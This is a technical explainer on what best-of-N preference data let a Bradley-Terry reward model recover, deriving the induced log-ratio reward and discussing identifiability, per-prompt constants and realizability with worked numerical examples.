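# What Best-of-N Preference Data Reveal About a Reward Function, and Why Realizability Is Assumed

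## Best-of-N preference data and the two questions they raise

Each item in a best-of-N preference dataset consists of a prompt, a chosen response, and a rejected response. The chosen response is the best of N candidates that a language model wrote for that prompt. Developers use these pairs to train a reward model, a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, higher for better responses. Reinforcement learning can then train a language model to write responses that score higher.

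In best-of-N preference data, a judge picks the best of N candidate responses. A reward model trained on this data does not generally learn the judge's own scores. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, showed that for suitably built pairs, the training loss has a different target, which ranks responses in the same order as the judge but with different gaps between their scores. We call this target the induced reward. Whether a particular reward model can express it is a separate question.

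"Best-of-N" also refers to a run-time method in which a system draws N responses and returns the one that an already trained reward model scores highest. Sriraman and Block (2026) study this method in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. In best-of-N preference data, the selections are made first and the reward model is learned from them.

### Training a reward model from pairs

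The attraction of pairs, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, point out, is that people find it far easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to put a calibrated score on either. The price is that someone must then turn comparisons back into scores, which takes an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, then $y$ beats $y'$ with probability

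$$\Pr(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The formula applies it to the margin, which is the difference between the two responses' scores. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time, a response that is one point ahead wins about 73% of the time, and one that is three points ahead wins about 95% of the time. Because the formula uses only margins, adding the same number to every score for a prompt does not change any prediction.

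Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from observed preferences. For a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, the Bradley-Terry loss is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the observed preference. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response is two points ahead, and 2.13 when it is two points behind. An optimizer adjusts the reward model's parameters until the average loss over the dataset stops falling.

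### The judge and the candidates

The judge can be a human annotator, an older reward model or another language model. Pukdee and colleagues replace all of these with one idealized judge, who has a scoring function $r^*(x,y)$ and always picks the candidate with the highest score. Ties for the highest score never occur. The function is called the latent reward because nobody observes its values. The dataset records only which candidate won, not by how much.

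This is a slightly odd setting for the Bradley-Terry model, which is classically used when the judge chooses at random with the probabilities the formula gives. Here the judge is perfectly consistent, and the formula is used only in the loss. Any randomness in the pairs comes from sampling the responses.

The N candidates are independent draws from the base distribution, $P_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$, which gives the probability of each response $y$ to a prompt $x$, so the same response can appear twice. A language model at a fixed temperature defines a base distribution. Switching to another model, or filtering the output before the judge sees it, changes that distribution.

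Take one prompt with three possible responses, a, b and c, each with base probability 1/3. The judge ranks a worst and c best. With N = 2 there are nine equally likely ordered draws, and the best candidate is a in one of them (both draws are a), b in three, and c in five. For any N, response a wins only if every draw is a, which has probability $(1/3)^N$. Response c wins if at least one draw is c, which has probability $1 - (2/3)^N$. Response b wins with the remaining probability, $(2/3)^N - (1/3)^N$. At N = 4 the probabilities are 1/81 for a, 15/81 for b and 65/81 for c.

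### Four ways to choose the rejected response

The rejected response can come from the same N candidates as the chosen one or from fresh draws, and the choice matters a good deal. In each of the four constructions below, the developer discards any pair whose two responses are identical.

| Construction | Rejected response | Wrong-order pairs in the example, N = 2 | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-vs-independent | a fresh draw from the base distribution | 28% | analysis |
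| Best-vs-worst-independent | the worst of a separate set of N draws | 11% | analysis |
| Best-vs-random | a random one of the other N − 1 candidates | 0% | practice |
| Best-vs-worst | the worst of the same N candidates | 0% | practice |

A wrong-order pair is one whose chosen response has the lower latent reward. Even a consistent judge can produce such pairs. Suppose both candidates are a, so a wins by default, and the fresh draw is c, which the judge would prefer to a. The best-vs-independent pair then lists a as chosen and c as rejected, although the judge never compared them. This cannot happen when both responses come from the same candidate set, because the winner has already beaten every other candidate in it.

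With N = 2 there is only one other candidate, so best-vs-random and best-vs-worst are both ordinary pairwise comparisons between two sampled responses. The two constructions differ when N ≥ 3.

Best-vs-random became widespread through UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts, each with four responses scored by GPT-4. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes the common two-response version, which pairs the top-scored response, as chosen, with a random one of the other three, as rejected. *Tulu 3* (2024) uses nearly the same recipe for the open Tülu 3 models, but requires the rejected response to have a lower rating than the chosen one.

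Best-vs-worst pairing is at least as common. *DCRM* (2025), a paper on measuring the quality of response pairs, treats it as the conventional method. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) used it to train reward models, drawing 64 candidates per prompt and running a tournament to find the best and the worst. According to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the developers of this Japanese model family drew four responses per prompt, had another language model score them, and paired the highest with the lowest. They used the pairs for direct preference optimization, which fits the language model to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

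The constructions also differ in how many responses the judge must evaluate. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them on a pool of 30 language models. A random pair requires judging two responses per prompt, the UltraFeedback recipe requires four, and finding the best and worst of the whole pool requires all 30.

None of these pipelines matches the idealized setting exactly. Four responses from four different models are not four independent draws from one distribution. Integer scores from 1 to 10 produce ties, which the theory excludes and the LLM-jp-4 team broke at random. That team also dropped helpfulness pairs whose scores were less than two points apart, and any pair in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. The remaining pairs are therefore not a plain best-vs-worst sample. The theory is best read as describing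 the main mechanism without these details.

Pukdee and colleagues introduced the two independent constructions for analysis. The chosen and rejected responses are independent given the prompt, which makes an exact formula for the induced reward possible. A developer could build such pairs on purpose with a few extra draws, but the common recipes take both responses from the same set.

### The hypothesis class and the amount of data

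A reward model has a fixed architecture, so varying its parameters can produce only a limited set of functions, called the hypothesis class $\mathcal{H}$. In their experiments on UltraFeedback prompts, Pukdee and colleagues froze the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained only a linear layer on top. Their hypothesis class therefore consists of all weighted sums of the features that the frozen model computes. If two responses have identical features, every function in this class gives them the same score, however many pairs the developer collects.

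The number of pairs is a separate limit. Write $P$ for the distribution that a construction gives over triples of prompt, chosen response and rejected response. With unlimited data, the average loss becomes an expected value,

$$\mathcal{L}_P(r) = \mathbb{E}_P\left[-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)\right],$$

and there is no sampling noise left in it. The induced reward is the function that minimizes this expected loss when $r$ may be any function at all. The in-class minimizer is the function that minimizes it among the members of $\mathcal{H}$. (For best-vs-random and best-vs-worst pairs the unrestricted minimum does not exist, a complication with its own consequences.)

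With finite data, the trained reward model differs from the in-class minimizer by some estimation error. In the three-response example with best-vs-independent pairs and N = 2, response b is chosen in three quarters of the pairs that contain a and b. A developer who has only eight such pairs has about a one in ten chance of seeing b chosen in all of them, and would then conclude that a never wins. More pairs fix this, but the two problems that follow remain even with unlimited data.

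### Identifiability and realizability

Suppose the judge's latent scores for a, b and c are either 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 1 and 100. The judge picks the same winner from every candidate set in both cases, so the two latent rewards generate the same distribution of data under all four constructions. No learning method could tell them apart, even with infinitely many pairs and a reward model of unlimited flexibility. This is a failure of identifiability, which concerns what unlimited data determine.

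In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) call a preference model identifiable if an infinite, exhaustive set of its preferences is enough to infer a reward function that is behaviorally equivalent to the true one. They were writing about stretches of an agent's behavior, but the definition also applies to chatbot responses. A claim of identifiability must specify what counts as equivalent, because data can determine the order of a, b and c without determining the distances between them.

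Realizability means that the reward model class $\mathcal{H}$ contains the function that minimizes the loss. Suppose a crude reward model scores each response as a weight times its length, and responses a, b and c are 100, 200 and 300 words long. For any weight, the score changes by the same amount from a to b as from b to c. The latent scores 0, 1 and 2 are also equally spaced, so this class can express the latent reward perfectly, up to a constant, which the loss ignores.

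It still cannot express the induced reward. In best-vs-independent pairs with N = 2, b is chosen over a three times as often as the reverse, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry margin of log 3, about 1.10. Between b and c, c is chosen five times for every three times that b is, which corresponds to a margin of about 0.51. No weight on length can produce these unequal margins. The in-class minimizer gives two equal margins of about 0.76. It happens to rank the three responses correctly, but both margins are wrong and would remain wrong even with unlimited data.

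So realizability here is a condition on the induced reward, not the latent one. A class can also contain the induced reward without containing the latent one. For example, changing the latent scores to 0, 1 and 100 leaves the data and the induced reward unchanged, but the class may well contain nothing resembling those scores. This does no harm, because the loss does not use the latent values.

The two are easy to confuse because $r^*$ means different things in different papers. In the general theory of Pukdee and colleagues, $r^*$ is the target that the Bradley-Terry fit recovers, and the case is realizable when $r^*$ belongs to $\mathcal{H}$. In their best-of-N paper, $r^*$ is the judge's latent reward, and the fit recovers the induced reward instead. Their accuracy guarantee for best-vs-independent pairs therefore assumes that $\mathcal{H}$ contains the induced reward, but does not require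 it to contain $r^*$.

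## The reward function that best-of-N data induce

For best-vs-independent pairs, the induced reward has an exact formula. Up to a constant, a response's reward is the logarithm of a ratio, its probability of being selected as the best of $N$ divided by its probability under the base distribution. Pukdee and colleagues derive this formula from a general result about the Bradley-Terry loss and a short calculation about best-of-N sampling. All logarithms below are natural. Each formula is for a single prompt $x$, so $r(y)$ is short for $r(x,y)$.

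### The conditional preference distribution

Fix a prompt $x$ and two different responses $y$ and $y'$. Some pairs in the dataset list $y$ as chosen and $y'$ as rejected, and others may list them the other way round. The conditional preference distribution is the fraction of these pairs in which $y$ is the chosen one:

$$\omega(y \succ y') = \frac{P(y,y')}{P(y,y') + P(y',y)}.$$

Here $P(y,y')$ is the probability of a pair with $y$ chosen and $y'$ rejected. In their general theory, Pukdee and colleagues treat this fraction as the preference information in a dataset, whatever process produced the pairs. The fraction does not depend on how often the two responses are paired, so discarding a random half of the pairs containing both $y$ and $y'$ would not change it.

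In the three-response example with best-vs-independent pairs and N = 2, the chosen response is a, b or c with probability 1/9, 3/9 or 5/9, and the rejected response is each with probability 1/3. The pair with b chosen and a rejected therefore has probability 3/27, and the reverse has probability 1/27, so b wins 3/4 of its pairs with a. Similarly, c wins 5/8 of its pairs with b and 5/6 of its pairs with a. Discarding pairs of identical responses doesn't change these fractions, because it multiplies the probabilities of all remaining pairs for the prompt by the same factor.

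These fractions matter because the Bradley-Terry loss depends on the reward function only through how well it predicts them. Write $\omega$ for the fraction and $\Delta$ for the margin $r(y) - r(y')$. The average loss over the pairs containing $y$ and $y'$ is

$$-\omega \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-\omega)\log \sigma(-\Delta).$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to $\Delta$ is $\sigma(\Delta) - \omega$. As $\Delta$ increases, the loss falls while the predicted probability $\sigma(\Delta)$ is below the true fraction $\omega$ and rises once it is above, so the minimum is where $\sigma(\Delta) = \omega$. Solving for the margin gives $\Delta = \log\frac{\omega}{1-\omega}$, the log odds. For b against a, the odds are 3 to 1, so the best margin is $\log 3$.

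For the whole dataset, Pukdee and colleagues write the expected loss as a constant plus a weighted sum, over all pairs of responses, of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true fraction and the predicted probability. This divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are equal. If some reward function matches every fraction, it minimizes the loss, and any other minimizer must match every fraction too.

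### When one score per response is enough

Such a function need not exist. Every pair of responses has its own best margin, but a reward function has only one score per response, so the margin of c over a must equal the margin of c over b plus that of b over a. The example meets this condition. The odds are 3 to 1 for b over a, 5 to 3 for c over b, and 5 to 1 for c over a, and $\log 3 + \log\frac{5}{3} = \log 5$. If c had won only two thirds of its pairs with a, no three scores could have matched all three fractions.

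*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), a paper on human comparisons, gives the general test for a finite, connected set of comparisons. An exact Bradley-Terry reward exists if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every cycle. Pukdee and colleagues use an equivalent condition. They call a conditional preference distribution representable when there is a positive function $h$ such that

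$$\frac{P(y,y')}{P(y',y)} = \frac{h(y)}{h(y')}$$

for every pair that occurs in the data. The left side is the odds of $y$ over $y'$. Under a Bradley-Terry model these odds are $\sigma(\Delta)/\sigma(-\Delta) = e^{\Delta}$, so $h = e^{r}$ satisfies the condition. Conversely, given such an $h$, the scores $r = \log h$ reproduce all the odds.

### Independent draws fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly

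Suppose the chosen response comes from a distribution $p_+$ and the rejected response comes, independently, from $p_-$. The probability of a pair is then a product, $p_+(y)\,p_-(y')$, and the odds become

$$\frac{P(y,y')}{P(y',y)} = \frac{p_+(y)\,p_-(y')}{p_+(y')\,p_-(y)} = \frac{p_+(y)/p_-(y)}{p_+(y')/p_-(y')}.$$

This has the required form with $h = p_+/p_-$. The conditional preference distribution is therefore representable, and the function that minimizes the loss is

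$$r(y) = \log\frac{p_+(y)}{p_-(y)} + c.$$

The constant $c$ is arbitrary and may differ from prompt to prompt.

This argument does not require a latent reward or a judge who chooses at random, because all the randomness comes from the two independent draws. In effect, the reward model receives two responses, one from each distribution, and predicts which came from $p_+$. The best prediction uses the ratio of each response's probabilities under the two distributions. Pukdee and colleagues note that the same ratio appears in noise contrastive estimation, an older technique that trains a model to distinguish data from noise.

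Other papers interpret fitted rewards similarly. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) assumes that annotators choose between two items in proportion to an implicit preference distribution, and finds that the optimal reward is the logarithm of that distribution plus a constant. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) considers two sampling distributions and uses the log ratio to work out which distribution of rejected responses would make direct preference optimization converge to a given target model.

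The theorem of Pukdee and colleagues also has a converse. Any representable conditional preference distribution can be reproduced by drawing chosen and rejected responses independently from suitable distributions. If the preferences have scores $r$, rejected responses can be drawn from any distribution $\mu$ that gives every response positive probability, and chosen responses from the distribution proportional to $\mu(y)\,e^{r(y)}$. The log ratio of the chosen distribution to the rejected one is $r$ plus a constant per prompt, so these artificial pairs have the same conditional preference distribution as the original data. The converse does not show that the original responses were drawn independently.

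Even when Bradley-Terry scores fit the data exactly, the original responses need not have been independent. For example, a dataset might compare four responses only in fixed pairs, a with b and c with d, with b and d each winning three quarters of their comparisons. Scores of 0 for a and c and 1.10 for b and d fit these data exactly, yet the chosen response determines the rejected one. Pukdee and colleagues suggest treating strong dependence as a warning that the Bradley-Terry model may not fit, for instance when someone produced the chosen response by editing the rejected one. That warning is sensible, but the example shows that dependence alone does not prove a misfit.

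### How often each response wins

In best-vs-independent pairs, $p_-$ is the base distribution. The remaining task is to find $p_+$, the distribution of the best of N draws, written $P_{\text{BoN}}$. Two quantities are enough to describe it:

$$F(y) = \Pr\big[r^*(\tilde y) \le r^*(y)\big], \qquad F^-(y) = \Pr\big[r^*(\tilde y) < r^*(y)\big],$$

where $\tilde y$ is a fresh draw from the base distribution. $F$ is the response's percentile, the probability that a fresh draw is no better than $y$. $F^-$ is the probability that a fresh draw is strictly worse. With no ties, the only response exactly as good as $y$ is $y$ itself, so $F(y) - F^-(y) = P_{\text{base}}(y)$. In the example, $F$ is 1/3, 2/3 and 1 for a, b and c, and $F^-$ is 0, 1/3 and 2/3.

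Response $y$ wins exactly when the highest latent reward among the N draws is $r^*(y)$. The draws are independent, so the probability that none of them beats $y$ is $F^N$. This includes the cases in which every draw is strictly worse than $y$, so that $y$ is not among the candidates at all. Those cases have probability $(F^-)^N$, and subtracting them leaves

$$P_{\text{BoN}}(y) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N.$$

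For N = 2 this gives 1/9, 4/9 − 1/9 = 3/9 and 1 − 4/9 = 5/9, as before.

The formula is older than its use for preference data. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved it for run-time selection with a helpful picture. Lay the responses end to end along a line from 0 to 1, worst first, and give each a segment as long as its base probability. Drawing a response is then the same as dropping a point at random on the line, and the best of N draws is the segment under the rightmost of N points. All N points land to the left of position $t$ with probability $t^N$, so the rightmost one lands in $y$'s segment with probability $F^N - (F^-)^N$. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) instead counts copies of the winner:

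$$P_{\text{BoN}}(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\binom{N}{i}F^-(y)^{N-i}\,P_{\text{base}}(y)^{i}.$$

The term for $i$ is the probability that exactly $i$ of the candidates are $y$ and all the others are worse. By the binomial theorem, the sum equals the difference of powers above.

### The formula and the three-response example

Substituting $P_{\text{BoN}}$ for $p_+$ and $P_{\text{base}}$ for $p_-$ gives the induced reward for best-vs-independent pairs:

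$$r_{\text{BI}}(y) = \log\frac{P_{\text{BoN}}(y)}{P_{\text{base}}(y)} + c = \log\frac{F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N}{P_{\text{base}}(y)} + c.$$

With the constant set to zero, a response scores above 0 if selection makes it more common, 0 if selection leaves its frequency unchanged, and below 0 if selection makes it rarer. In the example with N = 2, the frequency of response a falls from 1/3 to 1/9, that of b stays at 1/3, and that of c rises from 1/3 to 5/9. Their scores are the logarithms of 1/3, 1 and 5/3, respectively. The table also gives the scores for larger N.

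| N | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c | Margin of b over a | Margin of c over b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.10 | 0 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 0.51 |
| 4 | −3.30 | −0.59 | 0.88 | 2.71 | 1.47 |
| 8 | −7.69 | −2.15 | 1.06 | 5.54 | 3.21 |
| 16 | −16.48 | −5.39 | 1.10 | 11.09 | 6.49 |

The order a, b, c is the same in every row, but the relative spacing changes with N. The gap between a and b is 2.15 times the gap between b and c at N = 2 and 1.71 times at N = 16, so changing N does more than rescale the rewards.

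The score of c barely changes. A response cannot win more than 100% of the time, so c's score cannot exceed log(1/p), where p is its base probability of 1/3. That limit is log 3, or about 1.10. The margins widen mainly because the other two scores fall.

Reinforcement learning usually trains a language model to maximize its reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models, multiplied by a weight $\beta$. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi et al., 2024) uses the standard result that, if the starting model is the base distribution, the optimal model is proportional to $P_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. With the induced reward and $\beta = 1$, this product is exactly $P_{\text{BoN}}$, so a single response from the optimal model has the same distribution as the judge's pick from N base responses.

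### Why the order survives

The table suggests that the induced reward always ranks responses as the judge does. Pukdee and colleagues prove it with a factorization from school algebra:

$$a^N - b^N = (a-b)\left(a^{N-1} + a^{N-2}b + \dots + b^{N-1}\right).$$

Put $a = F(y)$ and $b = F^-(y)$. The factor $a - b$ is then $P_{\text{base}}(y)$, which cancels against the denominator of the induced reward and leaves

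$$\frac{P_{\text{BoN}}(y)}{P_{\text{base}}(y)} = \sum_{j=0}^{N-1} F(y)^{N-1-j}\,F^-(y)^{j}.$$

Now let $y$ have a higher latent reward than $y'$, and let both have positive base probability. Every draw that is no better than $y'$ is also worse than $y$, and $y$ itself adds some probability on top, so $F(y) > F(y')$. In the same way, $F^-(y) > F^-(y')$, because $y'$ counts as worse than $y$ but not as worse than itself. The sum has only positive coefficients, so it is larger for $y$ than for $y'$ whenever N is at least 2. Taking logarithms preserves the order. (At N = 1 there is no selection, the sum is 1 for every response, and all scores are equal.)

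For N = 2 the sum is $F + F^-$, which equals 1/3 for a, 2/3 + 1/3 = 1 for b, and 1 + 2/3 = 5/3 for c. The logarithms of these values appear in the first row of the table.

The cancellation removes the need to compute $P_{\text{base}}(y)$, which for a long text requires access to the model's probabilities. Estimating $F$ and $F^-$ only requires drawing fresh responses and counting how many rank below $y$ or level with it. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* to estimate how well run-time selection performs for models that return text but no probabilities. The same count would give the induced reward of a particular response without any training, provided the judge is available to rank that response against the fresh draws.

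### When the rejected response is the worst of a separate set

Best-vs-worst-independent pairs need one more distribution, that of the worst of N draws. All N draws are at least as good as $y$ with probability $(1-F^-)^N$, and all are strictly better with probability $(1-F)^N$. Hence

$$P_{\text{WoN}}(y) = \big(1-F^-(y)\big)^N - \big(1-F(y)\big)^N,$$

$$r_{\text{BWI}}(y) = \log\frac{P_{\text{BoN}}(y)}{P_{\text{WoN}}(y)} + c.$$

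The proof about order also applies here. Factoring both differences puts $P_{\text{base}}(y)$ in the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The remaining numerator increases with the latent reward, and the remaining denominator decreases with it.

In the example with N = 2, the worst of two draws is a, b or c with probability 5/9, 3/9 or 1/9. Their scores are −1.61, 0 and 1.61, and at N = 4 they are −4.17, 0 and 4.17. The gaps between adjacent scores are now equal at each N, so the crude length-based reward model that could not express the best-vs-independent target can express this one, even though only the source of the rejected response has changed and the judge, the responses and the base distribution are the same.

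### How margins grow with N

The table shows margins that roughly double whenever N doubles. To see why, Pukdee and colleagues take the factor $F^N$ out of the best-of-N probability. With $\alpha(y) = F^-(y)/F(y)$, which is always below 1 for a response of positive probability,

$$P_{\text{BoN}}(y) = F(y)^N\big(1 - \alpha(y)^N\big).$$

Taking logarithms and subtracting the score of $y'$ from that of $y$ gives the margin of the best-vs-independent target:

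$$r_{\text{BI}}(y) - r_{\text{BI}}(y') = N\log\frac{F(y)}{F(y')} + B_N,$$

$$B_N = \log\frac{1-\alpha(y)^N}{1-\alpha(y')^N} - \log\frac{P_{\text{base}}(y)}{P_{\text{base}}(y')}.$$

As N grows, $1-\alpha^N$ rises from $1-\alpha$ towards 1, so its logarithm stays between $\log(1-\alpha)$ and 0. The ratio of base probabilities does not depend on N. So $B_N$ stays bounded, and for large N each extra candidate adds about $\log\frac{F(y)}{F(y')}$ to the margin.

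For b over a, the growth is log 2, or about 0.69 per candidate. At N = 4, the main term is 2.77 and $B_4$ is −0.06, which add up to the 2.71 in the table. For c over b, the growth is log 1.5, or about 0.41 per candidate. At N = 4, the main term is 1.62 and $B_4$ is −0.16.

Larger margins mean fewer pairs in the wrong order. Response c wins 62.5% of its pairs with b at N = 2, 81% at N = 4, and 99.8% at N = 16. With more candidates, c is very unlikely to be missing and let b win, so the data come closer to simply recording the judge's ranking.

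For best-vs-worst-independent pairs, the growth per candidate is

$$\log\frac{F(y)}{F(y')} + \log\frac{1-F^-(y')}{1-F^-(y)}.$$

The extra term is positive whenever $y$ is the better response, so these margins eventually grow faster. In the example, both neighboring gaps grow by about 1.10 per candidate.

### Why the frequency of responses shapes the scores

The judge's preferences enter these formulas only through the order of the responses. Everything else comes from N and the base distribution. Suppose the developer keeps the same judge but switches to a language model that writes a and b 10% of the time each and c the other 80%. With N = 2, $F + F^-$ is now 0.1 for a, 0.3 for b and 1.2 for c. The margin of b over a is still log 3, because a and b are still equally common, but the margin of c over b has risen from 0.51 to log 4, or 1.39. The larger gap is now between b and c instead of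 between a and b.

Real responses are long, and a model almost never writes the same one twice. The formula simplifies in that case. Sessa and colleagues write the best-of-N probability as the base probability times $F^{N-1}$ times a correction between 1 and N, which accounts for repeated draws. For a continuous distribution, the correction is N for every response. The induced reward is then

$$r_{\text{BI}}(y) \approx (N-1)\log F(y) + c',$$

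where the constant $c'$ absorbs the term log N. The response's own frequency has dropped out. What counts is how often the model writes something worse. How good the approximation is depends on how rare repeats are. Beirami and colleagues studied a standard formula for the divergence between best-of-N output and the base distribution, which also ignores repeats. They found it accurate when $N^2$ times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1.

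The logarithm of a percentile rises steeply at low percentiles and flattens near the top. With N = 4, the margin of a 50th-percentile response over a 10th-percentile one is 3 log 5, or 4.83, while the margin of a 90th-percentile response over the 50th is 3 log 1.8, or 1.76, although 40 percentage points separate both pairs. Even a response far above all others on the judge's latent scale has a margin of only about 0.32 over the 90th-percentile response, which corresponds to a 58% chance of winning under a Bradley-Terry model. A reward model that recovered this target perfectly would score poor responses much lower than average ones, but excellent responses only slightly higher than good ones. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that a reward with this shape is harder for a language model to exploit, but the formula alone is not enough to establish that.

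Best-vs-worst-independent pairs remove the lopsidedness. Under the same approximation, they induce the reward $(N-1)\log\frac{F}{1-F}$ plus a constant. With N = 4, the reward margin is 6.59 both from the 10th to the 50th percentile and from the 50th to the 90th.

Pukdee and colleagues summarize the base distribution's influence with what they call between mass, the probability that a fresh draw falls strictly between two responses in the judge's order. The more mass lies between them, the faster their margin grows with N, so a developer who can shape the base distribution can widen particular margins. The idea is useful, but they equate between mass with $F(y) - F(y')$, which also includes the probability of the better response $y$ itself. That hardly matters for long texts, but in the example the margin between b and c grows even though no response lies between them. The margin also depends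 on where the mass lies. In best-vs-independent pairs, 10 percentage points between the 10th and 20th percentiles add about 0.69 to the margin per candidate, while the same amount between the 80th and 90th adds about 0.12.

### The conditions behind the result

The log-ratio formula holds only if the chosen and rejected responses are independent. Pairs taken from the same candidate set break this condition, and their loss has no finite minimizer. The class of reward functions must also contain the induced reward, as an unrestricted class does, because otherwise no function in the class can match every fraction.

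Using $F^N - (F^-)^N$ as the distribution of winners assumes that the judge always picks the best candidate. If the judge sometimes picks the wrong one, the induced reward is still a log ratio, with the actual distribution of winners in the numerator, but the proof about order no longer applies as it stands.

Every response with positive base probability has a finite score. All N samples could be that response, so its best-of-N probability is at least $P_{\text{base}}(y)^N$. A response with base probability zero never appears in a pair, so the data do not constrain its score. Pukdee and colleagues also assume finite sets of prompts and responses, which is no real restriction for text of limited length.

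The assumption of no ties is the easiest to relax. Suppose the judge gives several responses the same latent reward and picks among tied candidates at random. Together, the tied responses win with probability $F^N - (F^-)^N$, which is divided among them in proportion to their base probabilities. They therefore all receive the same induced score, and the order between groups stays correct. But if the judge always breaks ties in favor of the shorter response, the induced reward ranks tied responses by length, as faithfully as it reproduces the judge's real preferences.

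## What the data leave undetermined in any hypothesis class

Latent scores of 0, 1 and 2 produce the same best-of-N data as latent scores of 0, 1 and 100, because a perfect judge only compares candidates. The same holds for any strictly increasing function $\phi_x$, possibly a different one for each prompt, that turns the latent reward into

$$\tilde r(x,y) = \phi_x\big(r^*(x,y)\big).$$

For any choice of N, base distribution and hypothesis class, training uses the same pairs in both cases, so it returns the same reward function. A restricted class might contain only one of the two latent rewards, but then the developer's assumption, not the data, has ruled out the other.

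The data determine how the latent reward ranks the possible responses to each prompt. In best-vs-random and best-vs-worst pairs, the better response is always chosen. Any two responses that the base distribution can produce will sometimes be paired, for example when the N draws contain one copy of the better response and N − 1 copies of the other. In the two independent constructions, the better response is chosen in more than half of its pairs with the worse one, because the induced reward preserves the order. So two latent rewards generate the same data exactly when they rank the possible responses identically for every prompt.

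Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, studied the same question for agents that collect rewards over many steps. In that setting the judge compares sums of rewards, so perfect comparisons can reveal a little about the distances between rewards, for example by showing whether one large reward beats two small ones. How much they reveal depends on the environment. A chatbot response has a single latent score and the judge never adds scores, so even perfect comparisons can't distinguish the score from any increasing function of it.

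### What an ordering cannot decide

An ordering of the responses to a prompt is enough to pick the best one. But reinforcement learning maximizes average reward, which also depends on how far apart the rewards are. Suppose one language model always writes b, while another writes c 60% of the time and a 40% of the time. The table compares them under two latent rewards that order the responses the same way, and under the rewards induced by N = 2 data when a, b and c are equally common.

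| Reward function | Scores of a, b, c | Average for the model that always writes b | Average for the model that mixes a and c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent reward, version 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Latent reward, version 2 | 0, 9, 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Induced, best-vs-independent | −1.10, 0, 0.51 | 0 | −0.13 |
| Induced, best-vs-worst-independent | −1.61, 0, 1.61 | 0 | 0.32 |

The two latent rewards rank the models differently, and no number of pairs can determine which ranking is correct. The induced rewards also rank them differently, even though they come from the same judge, because the rejected responses come from different sources. The base distribution can also change the ranking. If c makes up 80% of the draws and a and b 10% each, the mixing model's best-vs-independent average rises from −0.13 to 0.39, and it ranks above the other model.

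Knox and colleagues use a similar gamble to prove that noiseless preferences can fail to identify the best behavior. A risky action wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability, and a safe action pays 0. The risky action is better on average, but it would be worse if the win were 9. A judge who compares outcomes ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so these rankings can't show which action is better on average. The classical remedy is to ask the judge to compare the gambles themselves. Skalse and colleagues cite von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory, in which consistent preferences between gambles determine the scores up to a shift and a positive scale factor.

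The same problem arises across prompts. Suppose one model fixes a factual error on one prompt, and a rival improves the style on another. The judge's rankings show that each change is an improvement, but not which is larger, since $\phi_x$ can stretch one prompt's scores and compress the other's. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no algorithm based only on ordinal comparisons can systematically recover the most preferred model. They also collected 25,000 judgments of how much people would pay for better responses, and found that adding these to preference training improved results on benchmarks such as Arena-Hard. The proof concerns the choice between whole models, so ordinal data can still be useful for improving the answers to each prompt.

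### A free constant for every prompt

The fitted reward also has an arbitrary constant $c(x)$ for each prompt, which cancels in every margin. Pukdee and colleagues try to remove this freedom by requiring the reward to average zero over a fixed distribution of prompts and responses. But this is only one equation for the whole dataset, and each prompt has its own constant. With two equally weighted prompts, a developer can add 5 to every score for the first and subtract 5 from every score for the second without changing the overall average or the loss. Their theorem still includes $c(x)$. To remove it, the average must be zero for each prompt separately.

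A small hypothesis class may be unable to shift one prompt's scores without changing margins elsewhere. The architecture then fixes the constants, but the data still provide no information about them.

The constants are harmless in reinforcement learning on complete responses, because they add the same amount to the average reward whatever the language model writes. They matter when someone compares scores across prompts, for instance by keeping every response that scores above 4 or by looking for the prompts on which a model does worst. They would also matter if the system gave a reward at every step. Knox and colleagues give the example of an agent that loses a point per step until it reaches a goal. If two points are added to every step, the agent gains a point per step instead and does best by never reaching the goal.

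### Responses the base distribution never produces

If the base distribution never produces a fourth response, d, the judge's opinion of it has no effect on the data. A trained reward model will still give d a score, which comes entirely from how its hypothesis class extrapolates.

Language models usually give every text positive probability, but common sampling settings exclude unlikely words, and filters remove whole responses. A response that appears once in a billion draws is also effectively missing from a finite dataset.

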